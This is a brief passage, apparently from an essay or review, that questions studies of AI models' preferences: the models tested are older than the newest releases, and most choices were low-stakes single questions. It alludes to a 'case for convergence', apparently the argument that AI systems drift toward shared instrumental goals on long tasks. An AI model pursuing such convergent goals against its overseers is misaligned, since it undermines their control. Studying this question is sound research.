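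The models in these preference studies are also no longer the most capable. The newest proprietary models that Ajayi, Wasson, and Zhou and Ackerman tested are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. Nearly all the choices were single questions with nothing at stake, whereas the case for convergence is strongest for long tasks.
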